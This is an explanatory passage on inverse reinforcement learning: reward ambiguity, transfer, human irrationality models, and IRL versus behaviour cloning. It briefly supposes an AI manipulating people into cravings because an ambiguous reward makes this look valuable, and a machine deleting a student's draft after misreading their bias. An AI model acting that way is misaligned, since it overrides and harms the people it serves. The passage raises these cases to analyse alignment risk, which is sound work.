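### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually choose one action in each state and assume its reward is known. With 100 states, this supplies the 100 missing numbers. The known rewards and the choice probabilities determine the value of every state, and the remaining rewards follow from those values.

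Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". In the café example, a researcher who correctly fixed the rewards at the café and the gym, and set the reward for taking the gym road to zero, would recover the café reward. One who wrongly assumed being at the café had zero reward would recover the road reward. Both models would fit the original data perfectly, so testing them on more trips of the same kind couldn't reveal the mistake.

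The assumption is more believable when one option ends the task, such as leaving the fiction platform that Lee, Sudhir and Wang studied. Even then, zero could be the wrong value for some episodes. If readers dislike stopping at a cliffhanger, leaving there has a negative reward, and the model would overestimate the reward of reading the next episode by the same amount.

### Watching people in more than one environment

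A researcher who can watch drivers after the diversion doesn't need that assumption. If the drivers now go to the gym, the road reward is wrong.

Cao and colleagues proved more generally that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided they differ sufficiently and the agent has the same reward in both. The environments can differ in where actions lead or in how heavily the agent discounts the future. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. A wrong reward fits the behaviour in both environments only if it is a shaped version of the true one in each, possibly with a different h. With 100 states and four actions, the 200 values of h across the two environments would have to satisfy 400 equations, which usually leaves only the trivial solutions.

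The theorem assumes that the researcher knows the exact choice probabilities. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly the method can fail when they are estimated from real data. In its example, an expert earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In one environment, the expert's actions have no effect on the next state. In the other, a single action changes the probabilities of the next state by a small amount, β. The two environments pass Cao and colleagues' test for any β above zero, yet a reward with the sign reversed fits the expert's behaviour in both almost perfectly. In a new environment where actions do matter, that reward steers the agent towards the state the expert wanted to avoid.

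With β at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the expert would choose the better action about 50.2% of the time, compared with about 49.8% if the reward were reversed. It would take roughly 50,000 recorded choices to tell the two rewards apart with reasonable confidence.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle, θ. In each environment, some changes to the reward can't be detected from the expert's behaviour, and θ measures how far the sets of these changes for two environments point in different directions. When θ is small, a reward can be wrong in a way that is nearly undetectable in both environments. The upper bound on the error after transfer is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), so it is about 90 times larger at 6 degrees than at 60. In their simulations of a windy grid, rewards transferred better when the experts had faced stronger winds from two directions, which made the environments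 more different.

The guarantee is too weak to use in most cases. With γ at 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and the standard amount of randomness, one factor in the limit is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The researchers stress that this is the worst case. They also prove that a reward learned from a single environment transfers to others that are similar enough.

Demonstrations take experts' time, so it helps to choose the environments well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that picks the environment where another demonstration should reveal most about what is still unknown about the reward. It was tested on sets of 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. Used from the start, the method did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. It often picked mazes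 in which every goal was blocked. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another.

They also inferred rewards from 100 demonstrations in randomly generated environments, then tested those rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table shows how far each method fell short of the expert in the worst new environment, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

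| Method | Training environments all differ about equally | Some training environments are alike and others very different |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing environments | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| IRL, taking environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

With only one training environment, the inferred reward did worse than copying the expert. When the training environments all differed about equally, their variety made the largest difference and choosing among them added little. Choosing mattered more when some were nearly duplicates.

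These tests used tiny environments and simulated experts that followed the Boltzmann formula. Villin and colleagues also prove that some error remains whenever a new environment depends on something that none of the available environments can reveal. Researchers can change the friction under a robot or the layout of a simulated road, but it is harder to put people in a different city or job and be sure that they still want the same things.

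### Adversarial IRL and the disabled ant

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to recover a transferable reward from one environment by restricting its form. Adversarial IRL works like generative adversarial imitation learning but gives the classifier a particular structure:

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here D is the probability that an action came from the expert, π is the learner's policy, and f is a function that training adjusts. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, so exp(f) equals π and f equals log π. Left like this, the method would return the reward that fits perfectly and explains nothing. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

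f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The researchers train the networks g and h together, then discard h, which should have absorbed the shaping, and keep g as the reward. Because g depends only on the state, it can reward the agent for being at the café but not for taking the café road. It correctly gives the café a reward 2 higher than the gym's, but it can't be used to compare either with a dead end that nobody has visited.

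In one test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a movement that never appeared in the demonstrations. This policy scored 130.3, while a policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8 and failed to move forwards. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the inferred reward was good enough to produce useful movement but was far from a full substitute.

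A maze test was closer to the café example. The researchers moved a wall so that the expert's route no longer led to the goal. Only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward consistently found the new route. When the reward could also depend on actions, it encouraged the agent to keep taking the old route, which was now blocked.

The mathematical guarantee applies only under narrow conditions:

- Each action has one certain result.
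- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The possible moves link all the states, where two states count as linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same place, or through a chain of such links.

Many real rewards break the second condition because they depend on actions as well as states. Drivers dislike difficult turns as well as bad destinations, and readers mind paying for a chapter. If the agent enjoys the café road itself, a state-only reward will wrongly attribute that enjoyment to the café. The restriction can also harm performance even when nothing about the task changes. On a standard running task with the original body, adversarial IRL scored 1,840 with a reward that included actions and 892 with a state-only one. Lee, Sudhir and Wang kept actions in the reward, so they needed the economists' assumption as well as the classifier.

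### Keeping a range of rewards

Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, assigns probabilities to possible rewards instead of selecting one. It starts with a prior probability for each and raises the probability of those that make the demonstrations more likely.

In the café example, suppose the prior gives the café reward and the road reward equal probability. Both predict the same choices on the original map, so they remain equally probable after a million trips. A robot that learns of the diversion would then value the café road at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and would either choose the gym road, worth 7.2, or ask the driver. It would take the café road, now a dead end, only if the road reward's probability were above 80%. That probability comes entirely from the prior, so the designers' initial assumptions still determine what the robot does.

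Until recently, Bayesian IRL was mostly too slow for anything but small problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) made it faster by learning a range of Q-values first. A reward can be calculated from Q-values in one step, without solving the planning problem needed to calculate Q-values from a reward. The method learned to play two Atari games from raw screen images and 20 demonstrations, with scores close to those of a leading imitation method (701 compared with 740 in Space Invaders, for example).

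On 100 random grids with five short demonstrations each, the method's 90% ranges contained the true reward 90% of the time. An earlier fast method's ranges were badly overconfident and contained it only 52% of the time. Bajgar and colleagues could check this because they had generated the rewards themselves. They didn't repeat the check on the Atari games.

Planning for bad cases brought little benefit. Choosing policies for their average result under the worst 10% of plausible rewards raised that result only from 49.0 to 49.7, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal, and performance under the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9. The range of plausible rewards was more useful for deciding which demonstrations to request. In a simulated Moon landing, using it to choose where the next demonstration should start worked much better than choosing at random.

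### Finding out whether the ambiguity matters

A developer can test whether the ambiguity matters by constructing several rewards that fit the data equally well, for example by varying h, and computing the best actions under each in the environment where the system will work. If those actions are the same for every reward, the developer doesn't need to know which reward is right.

Route planning often passes this test. When a reward belongs to each stretch of road and there is no discounting, the h terms cancel along every route between the same two points. Closing a road removes some routes but doesn't change how the others compare. But nobody has driven on a new road, so its reward has to come from general features such as length and surface.

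The ambiguity is also mild for language models that only write text. Adding a token to a text always has the same result, so shaping does not change the best policy. Shaping can matter once a model uses software tools or talks to people, because their responses to the same action may change. For an auditor, the ambiguity matters even if actions always have the same results.

If the candidate rewards give different predictions, the developer needs data from a situation that distinguishes between them, such as the warmest plate in the worm experiment. A week of trips with the café road closed would be more informative than another year of trips with it open. The Mexican school experiment provided this kind of evidence. Without such data, the developer has to rely on an assumption and should report how the predictions change when that assumption changes.

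## What goes wrong when people are not rational in the assumed way

IRL can misread people when it assumes that they are rational apart from random slips. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who sets out on foot for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the shortest route, and eats there instead. A researcher who made that assumption would conclude that Alice wanted a doughnut. However, another branch of the same shop was closer to her starting point, and she didn't go there. More plausibly, she wanted to eat at the café and gave in to temptation on the way.

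A researcher needs a model of temptation to reach that conclusion. Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + kd) instead of the usual γᵈ. If k is 1 and a step is a day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, the same two amounts are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110. Ordinary discounting never produces this reversal, because 30 more days of delay shrink both values by the same factor. Alice changes her mind in a similar way as the doughnuts get closer.

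The program treats a person's preferences, beliefs and discounting as unknown, and works out which combinations make the observed walks likely. Given a record of three meals, two at the doughnut shop and one at the café after a detour that avoided the shop, it assigned a probability of 59% to the person preferring the café. A version that did not model temptation favoured the doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same record, 27 (54%) judged that the person preferred the café, which is weak evidence that people draw the same conclusion as the program.

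A test of Alice's walk gave clearer results. The researchers told 120 people that the walker knew the area and showed them earlier trips to the café. These people rated temptation the best explanation. People without this background more often suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer shop or preferred the doughnuts at the other one.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observing people's behaviour isn't enough to separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. A planner and a reward fit the data if together they produce the observed behaviour.

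Whatever a person does, at least three explanations fit:

- The person is rational, and the reward is 1 for every action they take and 0 for every other action.
- The person always picks the worst action available, and the reward is −1 for every action they take and 0 for every other action.
- The person wants nothing and follows fixed habits, and the reward is 0 for everything.

Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite that fits equally well. If planner p and reward R fit the behaviour, so does the reward −R with a planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative, because the two minus signs cancel. Alice's walk therefore also fits someone who has exactly the opposite preferences and is bad at pursuing them. A machine that adopted the opposite reward would work against her.

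Watching a rational person in several environments can narrow down their reward, but it doesn't help when the researcher doesn't know how the person chooses actions. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the researcher knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would add nothing. They add that a machine that assumes nothing about how the person chooses actions can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

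The ambiguity could also give a machine a reason to manipulate people. Suppose it can either leave someone alone, which is worth 10 under their real reward, or make them crave something that is easy to supply. The craving leads to behaviour worth 6 under the real reward, but worth 100 if the craving counts as what the person wants. A machine that gives the second interpretation a 5% probability would value manipulation at 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 100 = 10.7, and would choose it because this is more than 10.

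### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. A standard measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Under the usual rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule favours the wrong explanations:

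1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can compute the behaviour by applying one to the other. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

2. The three explanations in the list above need little more than a description of the behaviour. For example, one instruction can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

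3. A realistic explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include such details.

4. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so the true reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

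The proof covers steps 1, 2 and 4 for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. Step 3 is a conjecture. The evidence for it is that people disagree about which behaviour is rational and nobody has found a simple rule for deciding.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He argued that the difficulty would remain even with complete data on a person's behaviour and unlimited computing power, because neither would show which parts of that behaviour a machine should improve on to do better than the person.

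In 2017, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans examined the danger of assuming that people make one kind of mistake when they make another. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) cites their work and illustrates the danger with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a researcher who attributed the missed deadline to short-sightedness might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine that acted on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

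### How people infer each other's aims anyway

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about one another that don't come from observation, such as that most people are fairly competent at pursuing their goals. Designers can build the same assumptions into a machine. These assumptions easily rule out the theory that someone hates everything she chooses, but they help less in subtle cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

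What people say is also evidence of what they want. Alice could say she regrets the doughnuts, and viewers in Bao's study of short dramas revealed how much they planned to watch. The theorem still applies, because speaking is also behaviour and some planner would make people say the opposite of what they want. Statements become useful once a researcher assumes that people usually mean what they say, which is easier to defend than a full model of temptation. Even so, changing the order of survey questions can change what people say about their values.

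Another possibility is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player has a very strong hand, but her opponent's confidence suggests that his is better. She calls his bet. She might have relied on her cards and called to win the money, or relied on his manner and called expecting to lose, because she wanted to flatter him. Her reasoning would show which explanation is right, provided that someone could interpret it correctly.

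Many tasks don't require fully separating people's aims from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that IRL can perform well on well-specified problems, and an app that suggests routes can be useful even if it copies a few bad habits from drivers. Their result is a bigger problem for Russell's proposal, in which machines would help people with almost anything they value.

### Which errors do the most damage

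No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much a wrong model distorts the inferred reward. Some errors are harmless. As in the three-route example, a wrong guess about how randomly people choose only rescales the reward, so the best policy stays the same.

Other errors are much more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that slight errors in the discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose someone is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward 20 steps later. If their actual discount factor is 0.95, the later reward must be 2.8. A researcher who assumed 0.99 would infer 1.2, and one who assumed 0.9 would infer 8.2.

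Reward shaping can make the error larger still. When a researcher assumes a discount factor of g, rewards that differ by gE[h(s′)] − h(s) fit the data equally well, for any function h of the state. If the person's real discount factor is γ, the h terms no longer cancel, and (g − γ)E[h(s′)] is left over at every step. If g is too high by 0.01 and h is 1,000, the remainder is 10 per step, and h can be made arbitrarily large without changing the fit. Wrong transition probabilities leave a similar remainder because they give the wrong average for h(s′). In practice, researchers usually restrict the reward to a few features or discourage large values, which makes the worst cases less likely.

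### The gym membership problem

Knowing exactly how someone discounts the future may not be enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a person who can join a gym or go home. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits one step after that give +30.

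Suppose that the person discounts hyperbolically, with k equal to 1. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home now looks better. What the person does depends on how they deal with this change of mind:

- A resolute person sticks to the plan, joins and exercises.
- A naive person joins, then goes home.
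- A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and never joins.

The same reward leads to three different kinds of behaviour. A researcher who assumed ordinary discounting might conclude that the naive person enjoys paying for memberships.

This table compares the original reward with an invented alternative. The last two rows give the total value of joining and exercising, as judged at the start.

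| | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the gym | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −40 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Going home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| Total with hyperbolic discounting | 1 | 1 |
| Total with ordinary discounting, γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −7.1 |

The two rewards predict the same choices for each of the three kinds of person, so even a researcher who knew which kind they were watching couldn't tell the rewards apart. But a machine that planned with ordinary discounting would send the person to the gym under the original reward and keep them away from it under the alternative.

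Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any task of limited length if the person and the machine discount the first step differently. In this example, the person multiplies a reward one step away by 0.5 and the machine multiplies it by 0.9. A machine that helps people resist temptation has to discount differently from them, so it can't learn what to aim for from their behaviour alone. The person here could explain that they want to be fit and don't enjoy paying the joining fee.

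### Small errors in the human model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They prove that a tiny error in the human model can ruin the inferred reward when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. But their proof uses an imaginary person whose choices differ from the model at exactly the actions in the data, and real people are unlikely to differ from it in this way.

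They therefore add a condition. Roughly, if the reward for an option rises, people who already prefer that option must not switch to another. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't choose vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Under the precise version of this condition:

Average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far people's real choice probabilities are from the model's, and c is larger when choices reveal more about the reward. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error.

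The limit can still be too loose to be useful. If there are four actions, rewards are no larger than 1, and the discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.98, the paper's formula guarantees only that the divergence is at most 400, but the divergence is below 4.7 for any model that gives each action at least a 1% chance.

The researchers also tested simulated people who had to choose between a nearby square worth 1 and a more distant goal of unknown value. The map contained lava, and each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated that chance, and others were short-sighted. The error in the goal's inferred value grew steadily with the bias.

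They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. IRL had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad. Players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side. The team trained a policy to imitate these players, then ran IRL with models of the player ranging from near-perfect play to that policy. The closer the model was to the policy, the more accurate the inferred position.

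This result is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They add that two rewards with similar parameters can favour very different behaviour. The result is therefore most relevant to simple tasks whose designers already know nearly everything about the reward.

### Large errors, and mistakes that reveal more

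Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality could make their estimate of a person's reward worse than it was before they saw any behaviour. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards, as well as in a grid and a driving task. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a large one further away. A researcher who assumed Boltzmann rationality would infer that the distant reward can't be much larger.

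With the right model, however, irrational people can reveal more about what they want than rational ones. In the random environments, with 30 recorded steps, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality made behavior more informative than rational behavior at some strength. The driving task shows why. There are four possibilities for how much the driver values speed, so a guess would give the true reward a probability of 25%. The table shows the typical probability of the true reward after inference with the correct model. It also shows how similar the inferred and true rewards are according to a second method, where 1 is a perfect match.

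| Steps the driver plans ahead | Probability of the true reward | Similarity to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, so their behavior didn't show how much they valued speed. Drivers who planned fewer steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot.

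A rough model is often good enough. Assuming the right bias at the wrong strength, or mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another, usually worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. These results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, because treating a very short-sighted person as almost rational is a large error.

Chan and colleagues used only simulated people because they had no reliable way to check a real person's reward. Asking people what they want would require assumptions about how accurately they answer.

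### Learning people's mistakes from data

Researchers could try to learn how people plan instead of assuming a particular bias in advance. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner, using 8,000 demonstrations on 14-by-14 grids. The simulated people were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or hyperbolic discounters (naive or sophisticated). Each type was simulated with and without random errors.

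One version of their method first learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. The other had no known rewards. It started from a planner trained to act optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward a machine earned by acting on the inferred reward.

| Method | People without random errors | People with random errors | All |
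|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Neural planner, learned with some known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Neural planner, learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner gave the best overall results, but the neural network was less accurate than an exact planner. For people without random errors, the exact planner scored 96% even though it ignored their biases. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because the machine only had to find the best square, which most of these people eventually reached. This supports the view that a wrong model of human error can be good enough for narrow tasks.

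The experiment also shows the Armstrong–Mindermann problem in practice. When the researchers removed the optimal starting point from the version without known rewards, its score fell from 86% to 3%. Yet it became better at predicting people's actions on new grids, with accuracy rising from 64% to 72% for people who acted optimally. A researcher who compared the two versions only by their predictions would have chosen the one with the nearly useless reward.

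Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Someone who is learning breaks this assumption, because their mistakes change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways a person might improve. In one, the person's average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. In the other, their choices gradually approach Boltzmann rationality. For each, the researchers either prove guarantees for methods of inferring the reward or show that no guarantee is possible.

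More realistic models of people can pay off in practice, as they did when Laidlaw and colleagues trained their Minecraft assistants.

Language models could supply some of the assumptions people share, because their training text contains many explanations of why people fail to do what they intended. A researcher could ask a language model how plausible each explanation of Alice's walk is, then use the answers as starting probabilities for Bayesian IRL. Researchers would need to test the answers, because they may reflect common misconceptions about why people act as they do.

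### How to test models of human error

Experimenters can't directly observe what people value, but they can give people a goal, much as the worm researchers chose the temperature their worms would seek. For example, they could pay players to reach certain places in a game, add temptations, and mislead some players about the controls. They could then infer rewards using several models of human error and test which rewards lead to the right places in a new version of the game. The test should include many unknown features, because the optimistic results come from tasks with only one.

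When researchers cannot assign people's goals, they could compare the inferred reward with what people planned beforehand and what they endorse afterwards. If accounting for a few common biases were enough to make inferred rewards reliable across many tasks, the impossibility theorem would matter little in practice. If every task needed its own carefully built model of human error, IRL would mainly be useful for tasks people already do well, where copying them might work just as well.

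## Whether inferring a reward works better than copying behaviour

Behaviour cloning can produce a program that does a task badly even when the people it copied did it well. After a small mistake, the program may end up in a situation that no demonstrator faced, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error, and it is the main practical argument for inferring a reward instead of copying.

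### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a car has to follow a mountain road for T steps, and at each step the copied policy has a probability ε of steering into a ditch. The car never gets out, because no demonstrator showed it how, and it loses one point for every step it spends there. A mistake loses anywhere from one point to nearly T points, depending on how early it happens, so the average loss is roughly εT²/2. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the average loss is about 4.9 points, even though the policy steers correctly 99.9% of the time while on the road. If the car could return to the road after one step, it would lose only about 0.1 points on average.

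Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst-case limit for cloning as εT², or 10 points in this example. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, prove that the limit is proportional to εT for methods that practise in the environment and match the expert's rewards, as most IRL methods do. That is 0.1 points, ignoring a constant factor. A learner that practises ends up in the ditch during training, and a reward that penalises ditches counts every step it spends there. Cloning compares actions only on the road, so it counts the mistake once.

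Comparing 10 with 0.1 makes IRL look better than it is, because ε means something different in each formula. For cloning, ε is how often the learner picks the wrong action in situations the expert visited. For reward matching, ε is the largest gap in average reward per step between the learner and the expert, under any reward the method considers. The car in the example has an ε of 0.001 by the cloning measure but about 0.049 by the reward measure. The car would need a lot of practice to bring the reward measure down to 0.001.

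Practice can also reduce compounding error without an inferred reward. In DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, the learner acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on both these answers and the original demonstrations. The limit is then uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert could always recover within two steps, u would be about 2 and the limit 0.2. If even the expert could not recover from a mistake, such as ending up in a ditch, u would be close to T and the guarantee would be no better than for cloning. DAgger's main drawback is that it takes up the expert's time, whereas an inferred reward gives the learner feedback automatically.

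### When cloning is good enough

The εT² limit treats ε as fixed, but longer demonstrations also contain more information. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) accounted for this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, which analysed cloning with the usual log-probability objective. They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the learner applies one rule throughout the task. With n demonstrations and N candidate policies, their limit on the loss is proportional to T log(N)/n, compared with T² log(N)/n in the older analysis. For a task of 100 steps, the new limit is 100 times lower. They also proved that asking the expert for corrections can't improve on this without further assumptions.

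In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, longer tasks did not increase the cloned policy's shortfall once they adjusted the scores for length. However, their main theorem assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. This may not hold for a robot whose cameras miss something the human demonstrator could see. If the expert's choices are partly random, the shortfall can again grow with the square of the task length, T.

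A newer test shows that more data doesn't always improve play. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) uses a board game in which players steer a peg to hit a ball. Cloning from human play produced a policy that followed the ball but let its peg drift to the walls, where the human players' pegs did not go. The researchers then trained on 80,000 to 5 million steps of synthetic play. With more data, the share of variation in the expert's actions that the policy explained rose from 44% to 67%, but the policy remained about 0.015 goals per episode worse than the expert at every data size. The network had only two layers of 64 units, so a larger one might have made better use of the data.

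According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), cloning succeeds when the demonstrations cover the situations the robot will meet. A hundred varied demonstrations that include recoveries from mistakes may therefore be more useful than a thousand nearly identical ones. The survey advises checking the coverage and the training choices before blaming supervised learning for a failure. It also reports that cloning from human demonstrations has solved some tasks that the reinforcement learning methods it was compared with could not.

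Cloning sometimes beats reward-based methods. Swamy and colleagues cite tests in which cloning outperformed ValueDICE, a relative of Ho and Ermon's classifier method, on several standard tasks. The result can also depend on the amount of data. With Wiliński and colleagues' language model, IRL on its own beat supervised fine-tuning only when there were few examples.

### Robots that recover from their mistakes

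The most direct recent comparison of the two approaches on robot tasks comes from Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*. Their system, SAILOR, begins with a cloned policy and learns to correct it. It has a world model, which predicts the results of movements, and a reward model, which scores those results by how much they resemble the expert's. At each moment, it works as follows:

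1. The cloned policy proposes the next eight movements.

2. A planner makes 256 random changes to this plan and uses the world model to predict where each would lead.

3. The reward model scores the predictions, and another network estimates the value of whatever comes after the eight movements.

4. The planner concentrates on the changes that scored best and tries again, for six rounds in total.

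5. The robot makes the first movement of the resulting plan, and the process starts again.

The researchers tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door or putting a can in the correct bin, with between 1 and 100 demonstrations per task. It succeeded more often than a cloned policy trained on the same demonstrations, on every task and with every amount of data. The advantage was especially large when there were few demonstrations. For some tasks, the researchers collected up to 200 demonstrations, but the cloned policy stopped improving after about 100 and never matched SAILOR, even with five to ten times as many demonstrations.

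However, SAILOR needed practice, while the cloned policy had none. On the can task, SAILOR had 10 to 20 demonstrations and a budget of 500,000 practice steps, enough for at least 2,500 attempts. The experiment shows that practice with an inferred reward can help more than extra demonstrations, at least in simulation. It doesn't show that the reward had to be inferred, because the researchers did not give another learner the same practice with a simple reward for completing the task.

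### Rewards written as code

Inferred rewards are usually neural networks, which people can't read. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, a study from Apple, instead had a language model write the reward as a Python program:

1. The language model reads examples of expert and random behaviour, then writes several reward programs.

2. The system tests how well each program gives high rewards to the expert's situations and low rewards to the others.

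3. The language model sees situations that a program scored badly and rewrites the program. The best versions survive to the next round.

4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the best program. On some tasks, the policy's own attempts then serve as new examples of non-expert behaviour, and the rewriting continues.

The table shows success rates on tasks from BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds with written instructions. The true reward is the one built into the task.

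| Task | True reward | Classifier method, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Go to a door | 74% | 37% | 99% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| One policy for many tasks | 95% | 31% | 92% |

Agents trained on GRACE's reward programs can outperform agents trained on the true reward because the programs also reward progress, while the true reward comes only at the end. The comparison with the classifier method is less fair because GRACE's programs received an exact list of the objects in each square and their colours, while the classifier had to work from images.

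GRACE scored slightly higher than classifier methods with 200 demonstrations on three of four simulated control tasks, though most of these differences were within the variation between runs. It did worse on the fourth task, the humanoid, scoring 5,921 points against 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the language model was poor at interpreting the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's body.

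They also inferred rewards from 8 to 12 recordings per task of people using a phone's clock app, and used them to train an agent in AndroidWorld, a phone simulator. The reward program for setting a timer gives 0.2 points for opening the timer tab and 100 for entering the right digits, even if the timer has not started. If the instruction contains no time that the program can find, it defaults to one minute. A developer can read the program and change these choices. Reading the code also helps to catch mistakes, such as in the two-door task, where GRACE often wrote a reward that ignored the order in which the agent should open the doors.

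GRACE is good evidence that a language model's general knowledge can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations IRL needs. However, the researchers compared it only with other methods that use a reward, so their results don't show whether it beats cloning.

### Why judging can be easier than producing

Learning a reward first often works better in practice than cloning behaviour, even though the reward model learns from the same data and so can't add any information about what people want. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that learning a reward first makes no difference if reward models and policies can represent the same functions and training finds the exact optimum. The practical advantage may arise because checking a result can be simpler than producing it. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a timer shows the right digits,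 but a policy has to find its way through the menus to set it.

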